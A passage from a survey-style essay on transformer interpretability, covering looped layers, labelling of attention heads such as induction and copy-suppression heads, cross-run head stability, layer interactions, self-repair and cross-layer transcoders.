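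Byra and colleagues also checked whether different passes need different parts of the weights. They split each weight matrix into separate directions and removed 60 per cent of them from the matrices that compute the values in attention. When they chose which directions to keep for each pass separately, the model classified about 54 per cent of images correctly, compared with about 23 per cent when they kept the same directions on every pass. Many directions were important on nearly all passes, but the passes also used parts of the weights to different degrees.

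This differs from the stable heads that Olszowiec and colleagues found in language models, possibly because the image model has to go through all its stages with one layer, whereas a 24-layer loop can use a different layer for each stage. The number of layers can't be the whole explanation, since the heads in Huginn's four-layer loop barely changed either.

Sharing also reduces performance, by an amount that depends on the size of the state. With vectors of 384 numbers instead of 768, the single-layer image model reached only 68.1 per cent, compared with 78.2 per cent for 12 different layers. Widening the vectors helped, but running the layer 18 times instead of 12 made little difference.

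Designers can make the states that a layer receives more alike by changing the order of repetition. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, note that if a 48-layer model runs twice from start to finish, its third layer works at depths 3 and 51, where it may have to do different jobs. In their models, each layer instead runs twice before the next one starts. In a mixture-of-experts model with 6 billion parameters, this order did slightly worse on benchmarks until about 1.2 trillion training tokens, and better after that. Their explanation is less certain than this result, because if each pass replays the same stages, as Blayney and colleagues found, the third layer could have much the same job at depth 51 as at depth 3.

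Another option is to let the weights differ slightly between passes. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, found that the benefit of extra passes with identical weights levels off and can eventually reverse. They therefore gave each pass $\ell$ its own small correction to the shared matrix $W$:

$$W^{(\ell)} = W + B^{(\ell)}A^{(\ell)}.$$

The matrices $B^{(\ell)}$ and $A^{(\ell)}$ are narrow, so in a model with 300 million parameters, the corrections added only 1.1 to 4.3 per cent to the parameters outside the token table. The corrections barely helped with two passes but clearly improved predictions with four and eight, which suggests that exact copies become more restrictive as the number of passes increases. A model with twice as many separate layers still made better predictions for about the same amount of training computation.

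## Do attention heads of one type behave alike?

A looped layer has exact copies because its designers reuse its weights. Training can also produce unplanned copies by giving separate parts the same role. Researchers name these parts by role, such as curve detectors or induction heads, and then discuss each type in general. Whether an account of one part holds for others of its type depends a great deal on how researchers assigned the name.

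### One analysis for ten curve detectors

The clearest success comes from InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies images. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) found that many of the network's neurons are transformed versions of one another. For example, ten neurons detect curves, each at a different orientation. Convolution copies neurons exactly to every position in the image but does not rotate them, so training had to produce the ten versions separately.

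Let $f(x)$ be the list of the ten neurons' responses to a patch of image $x$, and let $g$ be a rotation by one step, which is 36 degrees if the orientations are evenly spaced. Then, at least approximately,

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x).$$

On the left, $g$ rotates the image, while on the right it moves every response one place along the list. For example, if a curve excites the third detector, the rotated curve excites the fourth. This property is called *equivariance*. Researchers tested it by rotating images that activate one neuron and checking that the others fire as expected.

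The weights have the same symmetry. If $W_{a \to b}$ is the connection from neuron $a$ to neuron $b$ in the next layer, and $T$ replaces each neuron with its rotated version, then

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}.$$

Take four curve detectors, 90 degrees apart, in each of two successive layers. There are 16 connections between them, but only the angle between two detectors matters, so there are just four different connections to understand. A detector excites the one with its own orientation in the next layer and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. With ten evenly spaced detectors in each layer, 100 connections would reduce to ten. (Each connection is a small grid of weights, and the grid rotates too.)

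Olah and colleagues compare this to a function pasted into many places in a program, where a reader has to understand the function only once. Convolution saves even more work, since it leaves one neuron to study per feature instead of tens of thousands of shifted copies. The researchers hope that an architecture with the right additional symmetries could make the early layers simpler by another factor of ten.

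Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of the curve detectors in *Curve Circuits*. They worked out the algorithm from the weights, used it to build artificial curve neurons by hand, and compared how the artificial and learned neurons responded to synthetic curves. The artificial neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This would be unlikely if they had misread the weights, although similar responses to synthetic curves don't guarantee similar responses to photographs.

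The method requires someone to find the family first, which can mean looking through many neurons. A family may lack a member or include a neuron with slightly different wiring, and an analyst who assumes perfect symmetry will miss these exceptions. Rotated families also become less common in the middle layers. Mirrored pairs are frequent there, but a mirrored pair saves at most half the work.

### How a head gets its name

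Attention heads get their names from what they attend to. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, a 2019 study of translation models, called a head "positional" if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position, such as the preceding token, at least 90 per cent of the time. Other heads attended to grammatically related words or to rare words.

For induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, the usual test is a sequence of, say, 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$ followed by a second copy $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$. The *prefix-matching score* is the average attention that a head pays, from each token of the second copy, to the token that came next in the first:

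$$S = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}},$$

where $r_{51}$ is simply the start of the second copy. A *copying score* measures whether the head also makes the attended token more likely as the next one.

Researchers use different thresholds to classify a head as an induction head. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head to be above the 95th percentile on both scores. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, take the top 2 per cent on the first score alone, or three heads in GPT-2 small and about 20 in Llama 2 7B. Because a top 2 per cent rule always selects the same share of heads, it would label some as induction heads even in a model that had none.

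A head's high rank is also weak evidence of how much the model depends on it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) disabled the five highest-scoring heads in several models and measured how much of the benefit from repetition was lost on repeated random text. The loss ranged from 3.6 per cent in GPT-2 Large to 63.7 per cent in another model. Other heads evidently compensated for most of the loss in GPT-2 Large, even though the test used the kind of text that defines the type, where we would expect the label to be most informative.

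### Which heads learn from examples?

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, but their evidence was weakest for large models. They found that more than 75 per cent of the final amount of in-context learning appeared during the short stretch of training when these heads formed, but warned that another change at the same time could be responsible. They had no ablation results for their full-scale models.

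Yin and Steinhardt ran such ablations on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They point out that Olsson and colleagues used "in-context learning" to mean that a model's predictions improve as a text goes on. Most other researchers use the term to mean *few-shot learning*, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in the prompt.

Few-shot learning seems to depend on a different type of head. To find these heads, the experimenters show the model ten examples of a task, such as words with their opposites, but shuffle the answers so the examples are useless. They replace one head's output with its average output on unshuffled examples. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task, and they call it a *function-vector head*.

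In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both types. But the scores were correlated, so removing the top induction heads also removed some heads that helped as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it much more, even when they kept the top induction heads.

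By Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The older finding therefore partly holds, but for a different ability from the one many readers had in mind. Induction heads are also indispensable on some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used synthetic sequences that a model can predict only by learning their structure from the context. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did only somewhat better.

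The effect of model size is the most important result for our question. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types mattered about equally for few-shot learning, while in the larger models function-vector heads mattered far more. A correct account of what induction heads contribute to the small model would therefore be wrong for the large ones, even though induction scores were similar across sizes. The training method matters too. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same overall pattern in grown and looped models, but these relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did.

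A head's type can change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

### One score, several jobs

Olsson and colleagues describe three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that all count as induction heads:

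| Head | Prefix matching | Copying | What it does on structured text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 | Repeats names and phrases |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 | Finds the matching word in another language |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 | Finds earlier lines of the same category |

The third head was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is a fruit or an animal. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Someone who had studied only the literal copying head would not have predicted this.

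In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) divide induction heads into two kinds. Suppose "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and the model is about to repeat the word. A *token* induction head attends to the next token to copy. A *concept* induction head attends to the end of the word, where models tend to store the whole word's meaning. To find concept heads, the team patched each head's output into a run without the repetition and checked whether it made the word's second token more likely.

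In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at copying verbatim. Removing token heads made it fail to copy nonsense, though it could still copy ordinary English words. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

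A single head may also do unrelated tasks. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten features most associated with each head in GPT-2 small and found that only 14 of the 144 heads had features that were all closely related. It infers that about 90 per cent of the heads do at least two tasks. One of them copies digits and also predicts the encoded strings at the end of some web addresses, and removing it harmed both tasks more than removing any other head in its layer. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that continues sequences, such as from "First" to "Second", and also completes acronyms. A name that describes only one of a head's tasks will not help us understand the head on text that calls for another.

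Ordinary text also differs from the test in that it rarely contains long exact repetitions. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured how far each head's behaviour departs from what an average would predict. The induction heads it examined ranked in the bottom third on this measure for natural text, but four of them showed the largest increases of any head on repeated text. In several other groups, heads that shared a label did not respond alike.

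*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) estimates that the classic induction pattern makes up less than 2 per cent of attention on prose. It also finds that a token after a two-token match draws more than twice as much attention as one after a single-token match, and a token after a three-token match draws even more. In the random test, nearly every match is many tokens long, so the score measures induction heads under unusually favourable conditions.

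The test can also miss relevant heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found heads in the model GPT-J that attend to the answers in a list of examples, much as an induction head would, but don't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

### How completely can we explain one head?

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to fully explain a single head rather than score many. They chose head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

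The team found this mechanism in the weights. They calculated how the head would change token scores if it attended to each token in the vocabulary, and for 84.7 per cent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most when the model was about to predict a given token, and in 95.7 per cent of cases it was that same token.

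They then trimmed the head so that it could only suppress tokens it attended to, and only those that the model was already predicting strongly. On web text, they compared the model's predictions with the trimmed head, and with the head's direct contribution replaced by its average, against the original predictions. If $D_{\text{trim}}$ and $D_{\text{remove}}$ are the average KL divergences, the explained share is

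$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{trim}}}{D_{\text{remove}}} = 76.9\%.$$

This is an unusually complete account of a component on ordinary text, but the trimmed head behind the figure still uses the original head's attention weights on the tokens that remain. So we know what kind of contribution the head makes, but can't yet predict how strong it will be in a given sentence. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain exactly when or how much the head suppresses.

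GPT-2 small has a second copy-suppressing head, in layer 11. Once the first head has suppressed "love", the model predicts the word less strongly, so the second head suppresses it less. If an experimenter disables the first head, the second often takes over the suppression. Even a perfect account of the shared mechanism would not tell us how much each head suppresses a word, because that depends on what the other has already done.

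The account transfers only partly to other models. Of all the heads in GPT-2 Medium, the two that stood out most on the team's attention test were among the three that counted most against the right answer in a task about names. The Pythia models showed weaker copy suppression, and the team had no mechanistic explanation for the larger models.

### The same heads in a different task

In that task about names, the model should complete a text such as "Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". Earlier research had traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice, *inhibition heads* pass on a signal to avoid that name, and *mover heads* copy the other name.

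In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the circuit again in GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the circuit for a second task, in which the model reads a list of three coloured objects and must give the colour of one. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78 per cent) were in both. Three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the score of a wrong answer were only in the first circuit, and three *content gatherer* heads were only in the second.

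The shared heads that detect repetition feed different parts in the two tasks. In the first, they help determine which name the mover heads ignore. In the second, the repeated object is the one in the question, so the same kind of signal helps determine where the mover heads attend. Someone who studied only the first task might describe these heads as part of a mechanism for avoiding repetition, which would be misleading for the second.

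The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they attended to all the colours and slightly hurt performance. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads, and the score-lowering head, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the first circuit. This shows that a mechanism can work in a new task if it receives the right signal. The intervention isn't a way of improving the model, because the researchers had to know the right answer to apply it.

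Score-lowering heads in GPT-2 small attend to all the names, but the one in GPT-2 Medium attends only to the repeated name and is the most important head for the final answer.

There is some evidence of reuse in larger models. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied how words in the context affect a model's answers about relations between things. In both Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, separate searches on subtypes of relation found 79 of the 80 heads that a general search had found. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that reuse can occur, but that researchers should not assume it will or won't occur in a new setting.

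### Do other models learn the same heads?

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five senses in which two models can have "the same" head: the heads may have the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar time in training, connect to similar partners, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights. Trott tested depth and timing for heads that attend to the previous token, the kind that induction heads depend on, in four sizes of Pythia model. Each size was trained nine times on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. The heads appeared after roughly 1,000 steps in all four sizes, somewhat earlier in the larger ones. Their depth varied considerably more than their timing.

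Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all heads, named or not. They trained each of 26 designs of small GPT-like models, with up to 12 layers, 5 or 50 times. They then matched each head to the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention patterns, measured by cosine similarity. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity between matched heads was close to 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Even 0.70 is less impressive than it sounds, because attention weights are never negative, so unrelated patterns can have a fairly high cosine, and picking the best match raises it further.

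Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and longer prompts made heads match less closely across runs. In later layers, the less stable heads also tended to matter more for the model's predictions, although the correlations were small and noisy. A better method of keeping weights small during training made heads in the deeper models more alike across runs, with almost no effect on performance. The residual stream was much more stable than the heads, so different sets of heads can apparently produce similar states.

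A comparison of much larger models suggests the same. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) examined 67 models with up to 117 billion parameters. When it broke attention down by token, each model's profile of a document had a correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the others. When it broke attention down by head, a model's profiles of different documents agreed almost perfectly (0.99), but profiles from models with different architectures agreed only weakly (0.37). Models seem to be more alike in which tokens receive attention than in how that attention is divided among heads.

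Some heads recur in similar places across models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found "universal heads" in the first or second layer of several Llama and two Qwen models. Removing them harmed many tasks at once and often made the output repetitive or incoherent. They seem to support basic functions that every task needs, so their recurrence is weak evidence that more specialised heads also recur.

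### Why a rotation is better than a score

For curve detectors, we know that the transformation between copies is a rotation, so we can rotate one detector's weights and check where they differ from another's. If they match, the analysis of the first detector, including how it connects to its neighbours, also applies to the second.

Nobody has a comparable transformation for induction heads. A head in GPT-2 small has four matrices of $768 \times 64$ weights, or 196,608 weights, but researchers label it an induction head based on one or two averages over random text. Two heads can have the same averages but respond to different contexts, write to different directions in the residual stream and feed different later heads.

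McDougall and colleagues' tests come closer to the kind of comparison that is possible with curve detectors. They let us compare two heads with quite different weights by their effect on each token in the vocabulary, and the same calculation works in another model. This is stricter than a score on random text because it checks the mechanism for every token. But it treats tokens one at a time, while a head processing real text reads a residual stream that many earlier components have written to.

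## How much computation exists only across layers

The theorems about depth prove that some tasks need several layers in sequence, but they don't establish how much of a trained model's computation does. To find out, researchers have to separate what each layer does alone from what happens only when several layers run together.

### Removing two layers, separately and together

Consider a toy network whose state is a single number, starting at 4. The first layer adds 2. The second adds half of whatever it receives, which is 3, so the final state is 9. Removing layers gives:

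| Layers that run | Final state | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 | 0 |
| Second only | 6 | 3 |
| First only | 6 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 5 |

The separate losses add up to 6, but the loss from removing both layers is only 5. The second layer adds the extra 1 only because the first layer has raised its input. Removing either layer removes this contribution, so the sum of the separate losses counts it twice.

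Removing two layers together can also do more damage than the separate removals suggest. Suppose the second layer adds just enough to bring the state up to 6, but the first layer has already brought it there, so the second adds nothing. Removing either layer alone leaves the final state unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 2. Garcia found a milder case of this when removing three layers from GPT-2 Medium.

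Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, turned this comparison into a measurement. Let $R_{12}$ be the result when both layers run, $R_1$ and $R_2$ the results when only one does, and $R_0$ the unchanged input $h$. The joint part is

$$U_{12} = R_{12} - R_1 - R_2 + R_0 = F_2(h + F_1(h)) - F_2(h).$$

In the first example this is $9-6-6+4 = 1$, and in the second it is $6-6-6+4 = -2$. The right-hand side is what the second layer adds after the first has run, minus what it would have added if the first had not run. The second sum in Dherin and Munn's expansion approximates this quantity when the steps are small, but Kim and Lim calculate it exactly.

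With three layers, we also have to take out whatever any pair can explain:

$$U_{123} = R_{123} - (R_{12}+R_{13}+R_{23}) + (R_1+R_2+R_3) - R_0.$$

For example, suppose the input is 0, the first two layers add 1 each, and the third adds 1 only if it receives at least 2. All three together reach 3, and $U_{123} = 3 - (2+1+1) + (1+1+0) - 0 = 1$. The joint part of every pair is zero, so comparing these layers two at a time would reveal no interaction.

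### The joint part in trained models

Kim and Lim applied this to five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B, using text from Wikipedia. They tested every run of two to six neighbouring layers, which takes 64 partial runs for each group of six. They then divided the length of the joint part by the length of what the last layer in the group actually adds. In the first toy example, that would be 1/3. These are the averages for four of the models, at the earliest and the latest point in training that the team tested:

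| Model | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.06 → 0.58 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.05 → 0.66 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.79 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.32 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

The joint part grew during training in all seven models and for every group size. By the end of training, running one layer changed the next layer's addition by 52 to 80 per cent of that addition's length. This is strong evidence against the idea that layers contribute almost independently, but weaker evidence against the idea that they refine a shared estimate, because a layer that corrects the previous one has to depend on it.

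In Pythia-1.4B, the joint part stayed near its starting level until the model had trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, or roughly 1,000 steps. Induction heads appear in the Pythia models around the same step. The two changes may be connected, but Kim and Lim tested only eight points in training, and their measure doesn't identify the heads or neurons responsible.

The figures for larger groups are harder to interpret because they aren't shares of anything and can exceed 1. For six layers, the calculation adds and subtracts 32 versions of what the last layer would write, one for each combination of the five layers before it. If these versions varied at random by only a quarter of their length, the result would be about $0.25 \times \sqrt{32} \approx 1.4$, which is the value for Pythia-6.9B. Some such variation is likely, because removing layers produces states that the last layer never receives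 in normal use, as Kim and Lim acknowledge. I therefore put more weight on the figures for pairs.

The length of the joint part also has no sign, so we can't use it to distinguish layers that build on each other, as in the first toy example, from layers that substitute for each other, as in the second.

To test whether the joint part matters for predictions, the team subtracted it from the residual stream right after the last layer of the group and let the remaining layers run. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Subtracting the joint part raised perplexity more than the control did in all 35 combinations of model and group size. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, perplexity rose 809-fold, compared with 2-fold for the random vector. In Amber-7B the two effects were often close. For groups of four layers, perplexity rose 1.1-fold with the joint part subtracted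 and 1.04-fold with the random vector subtracted.

This control is rather weak. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions probably points mostly in directions that later layers hardly use, while the joint part consists of what a layer actually writes. A fairer control would be another vector made from the same layer's outputs. So the test shows that the model uses the joint part, but not that joint effects matter more than individual ones.

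In six of the seven models, the four neighbouring layers that interacted most were early in the stack. In Pythia-410M, they were layers 5 to 8, and removing them raised perplexity from 34.7 to almost 16,000. Removing the four that interacted least, layers 18 to 21, raised it to 156. This fits the division that Csordás and colleagues found between the two halves of Llama 3.1 70B. But in Amber-7B, which has 32 layers, the four that interacted most were layers 27 to 30. The pair of layers that interacted most was also late in the stack in five of the seven models.

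A layer that interacts weakly with its neighbour may still be important. In Pythia-1B, layers 1 and 2 were the pair with the smallest joint part, but removing them did more damage than removing the pair with the largest.

The results give some support to the first view too. In all seven models, pairs of layers with more similar states tended to have smaller joint parts, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.66. The similar layers in the middle of a model may therefore be more independent than the rest. But apart from this comparison, Kim and Lim looked mainly at neighbouring layers, so they may have missed much of the interaction between distant ones.

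### When later parts make up for a missing one

When layers can compensate for each other, it is harder to learn a component's role by removing it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how often later components compensate for a missing attention head, an effect they call *self-repair*.

A head can raise the score of the right next token directly, through what it writes to the residual stream. Suppose this direct effect is 0.5. The experimenters replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which removes nearly all of the direct effect, and let the later components react. If the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is

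$$\Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3.$$

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary training text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the score of the right token.

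Part of the compensation involves no other head or neuron. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. A helpful head often writes in the same direction as other components, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which magnifies everything that is left. If nothing else changes,

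$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If the original score is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. Normalisation alone makes the head's effect look more than a third smaller.

Normalisation made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, on average, on the 2 per cent of tokens where that effect was largest. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values at 0 and 100 per cent. They also say that normalisation explains 30 per cent of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

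Neurons in later layers can compensate as well. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If we remove the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head, out of 11,008 in its layer, made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons that compensate differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 per cent of the tokens tested.

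A third possibility is that another head takes over the job, as backup heads do. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads for copying names also copy names in ordinary text, so they do more than fill in for other heads. The backup heads started copying names when given the state that the main heads normally read. They seem to stay inactive in a normal run because an earlier head has already done the work.

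The refinement view predicts this, since each layer would add whatever the current estimate still lacks. However, Rushing and Nanda's informal impression is that previous-token heads and induction heads, whose interaction best supports the second view, are not repaired.

Because of self-repair, a removal test measures both what the component did and how the rest of the model changes without it. Rushing and Nanda think this is often manageable when searching for circuits, because the search only has to identify the important components, and a few components matter far more than the rest. Describing what a component contributes, and how much, is harder.

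Experimenters can reduce the distortion. Setting the output of one head in Pythia-160M to zero raised the magnifying ratio $S/S'$ above 1 on every token tested, while replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text did so on about 91 per cent of tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend not setting outputs to zero, or holding the normalisation fixed during the test.

### One feature in several layers

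If several layers work on the same thing, a layer-by-layer list of parts will contain it several times. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from work at Anthropic. The prompt is "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which a model should complete with "Denmark". The researchers had trained a *transcoder* for each layer, a replacement for the MLP made of *features*. Features are artificial neurons, only a few of which are active at a time, and many correspond to a concept that people can recognise. The analysis contained a path of length seven in which every feature stood for Copenhagen, with the model amplifying the same information layer after layer.

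Researchers have two ways of merging such repetitions. A *crosscoder* describes the states of several layers with one shared list of features, so a concept that persists through ten layers needs only one entry. A *cross-layer transcoder* imitates the MLPs' computation instead. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the active features $a^\ell$ and the imitation $\hat y^\ell$ of the MLP's output are

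$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(E^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} D^{k \to \ell} a^k.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The matrix $E^\ell$ determines what the features detect, and $D^{k\to\ell}$ determines what the features of layer $k$ add at layer $\ell$. Training minimises the difference between $\hat y^\ell$ and the real output at every layer, plus a penalty for using many features at once.

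With this method, the Copenhagen features collapsed into features at layer 1. In the paper's comparison for a prompt about capitals, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps, down from 3.7 with separate transcoders. The shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not be how the model works. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version doesn't show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if it also happens in the original model, the simpler account misrepresents the model's mechanism. We therefore can't use the shorter paths as evidence that the layers do one simple step.

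### How much the replacement leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, which has 10 million features, and left the attention steps unchanged. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The team had chosen prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the two models might agree more often on easier text.

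The transcoder imitated the MLP outputs with an average error of about 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the error was 21.7 per cent even with 30 million features. These errors can build up from layer to layer, as in the bound for chained descriptions.

To study a particular prompt, the team therefore adds back whatever the features fail to explain at each layer, as an *error node*. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation at their original values. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because of the error nodes, which nobody can interpret or trace to a source. For one deliberately garbled request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace why the model refused.

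A better test is to change something in both models and check whether the effects are similar. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably in later layers. Explanations of neighbouring steps are therefore more reliable than those of a long chain.

Fixing the attention weights has the same drawback here as in Elhage and colleagues' test of two-head paths, because it hides why a head attends where it does. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the analysis traces the answer "B" back to the option labelled B, but doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

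### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer, or it could first identify the state as Texas.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then both raised the score of "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributed, alongside this two-step computation.

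The team tested this in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

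This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because the later computation produced the matching capital when given a different state. But the example was selected from the method's successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Even then, they say, it captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

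For addition, we can even prove that an intermediate step is necessary, at least for simple neurons. Suppose a neuron receives a contribution $u(a)$ from the first number and $v(b)$ from the second, and fires when the total is positive. We want it to fire only when the numbers add up to 5. It must then fire for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so both totals are positive. But

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)],$$

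so at least one total on the right is positive too, and the neuron also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. (Some newer models use neurons that multiply two such totals, which this argument doesn't cover.)

Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that could serve as this step. When it calculates 36 + 59, one feature detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and activates features for sums ending in 5. A parallel path estimates the rough size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts from 6 + 6.

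### Would better parts solve the problem?

Those who favour analysis by parts can reply that a layer is a poor choice of part. It contains thousands of neurons with different jobs, so we should expect its role to be hard to describe. If we choose smaller parts with clear meanings, we may be able to understand their interactions as well.

Recent work on neurons supports this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

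They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. If so, researchers could use one dictionary for most of the stack, which would make it much easier to combine descriptions from different layers. Still, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented related concepts.

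Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also call neurons sparse, easy to describe and predictable in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In one mixture-of-experts model, they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token, and the loss rose by just 2.9 per cent. They identify what a neuron does partly from the small circuits it belongs to, so their description of a neuron already includes some of its connections to other neurons.

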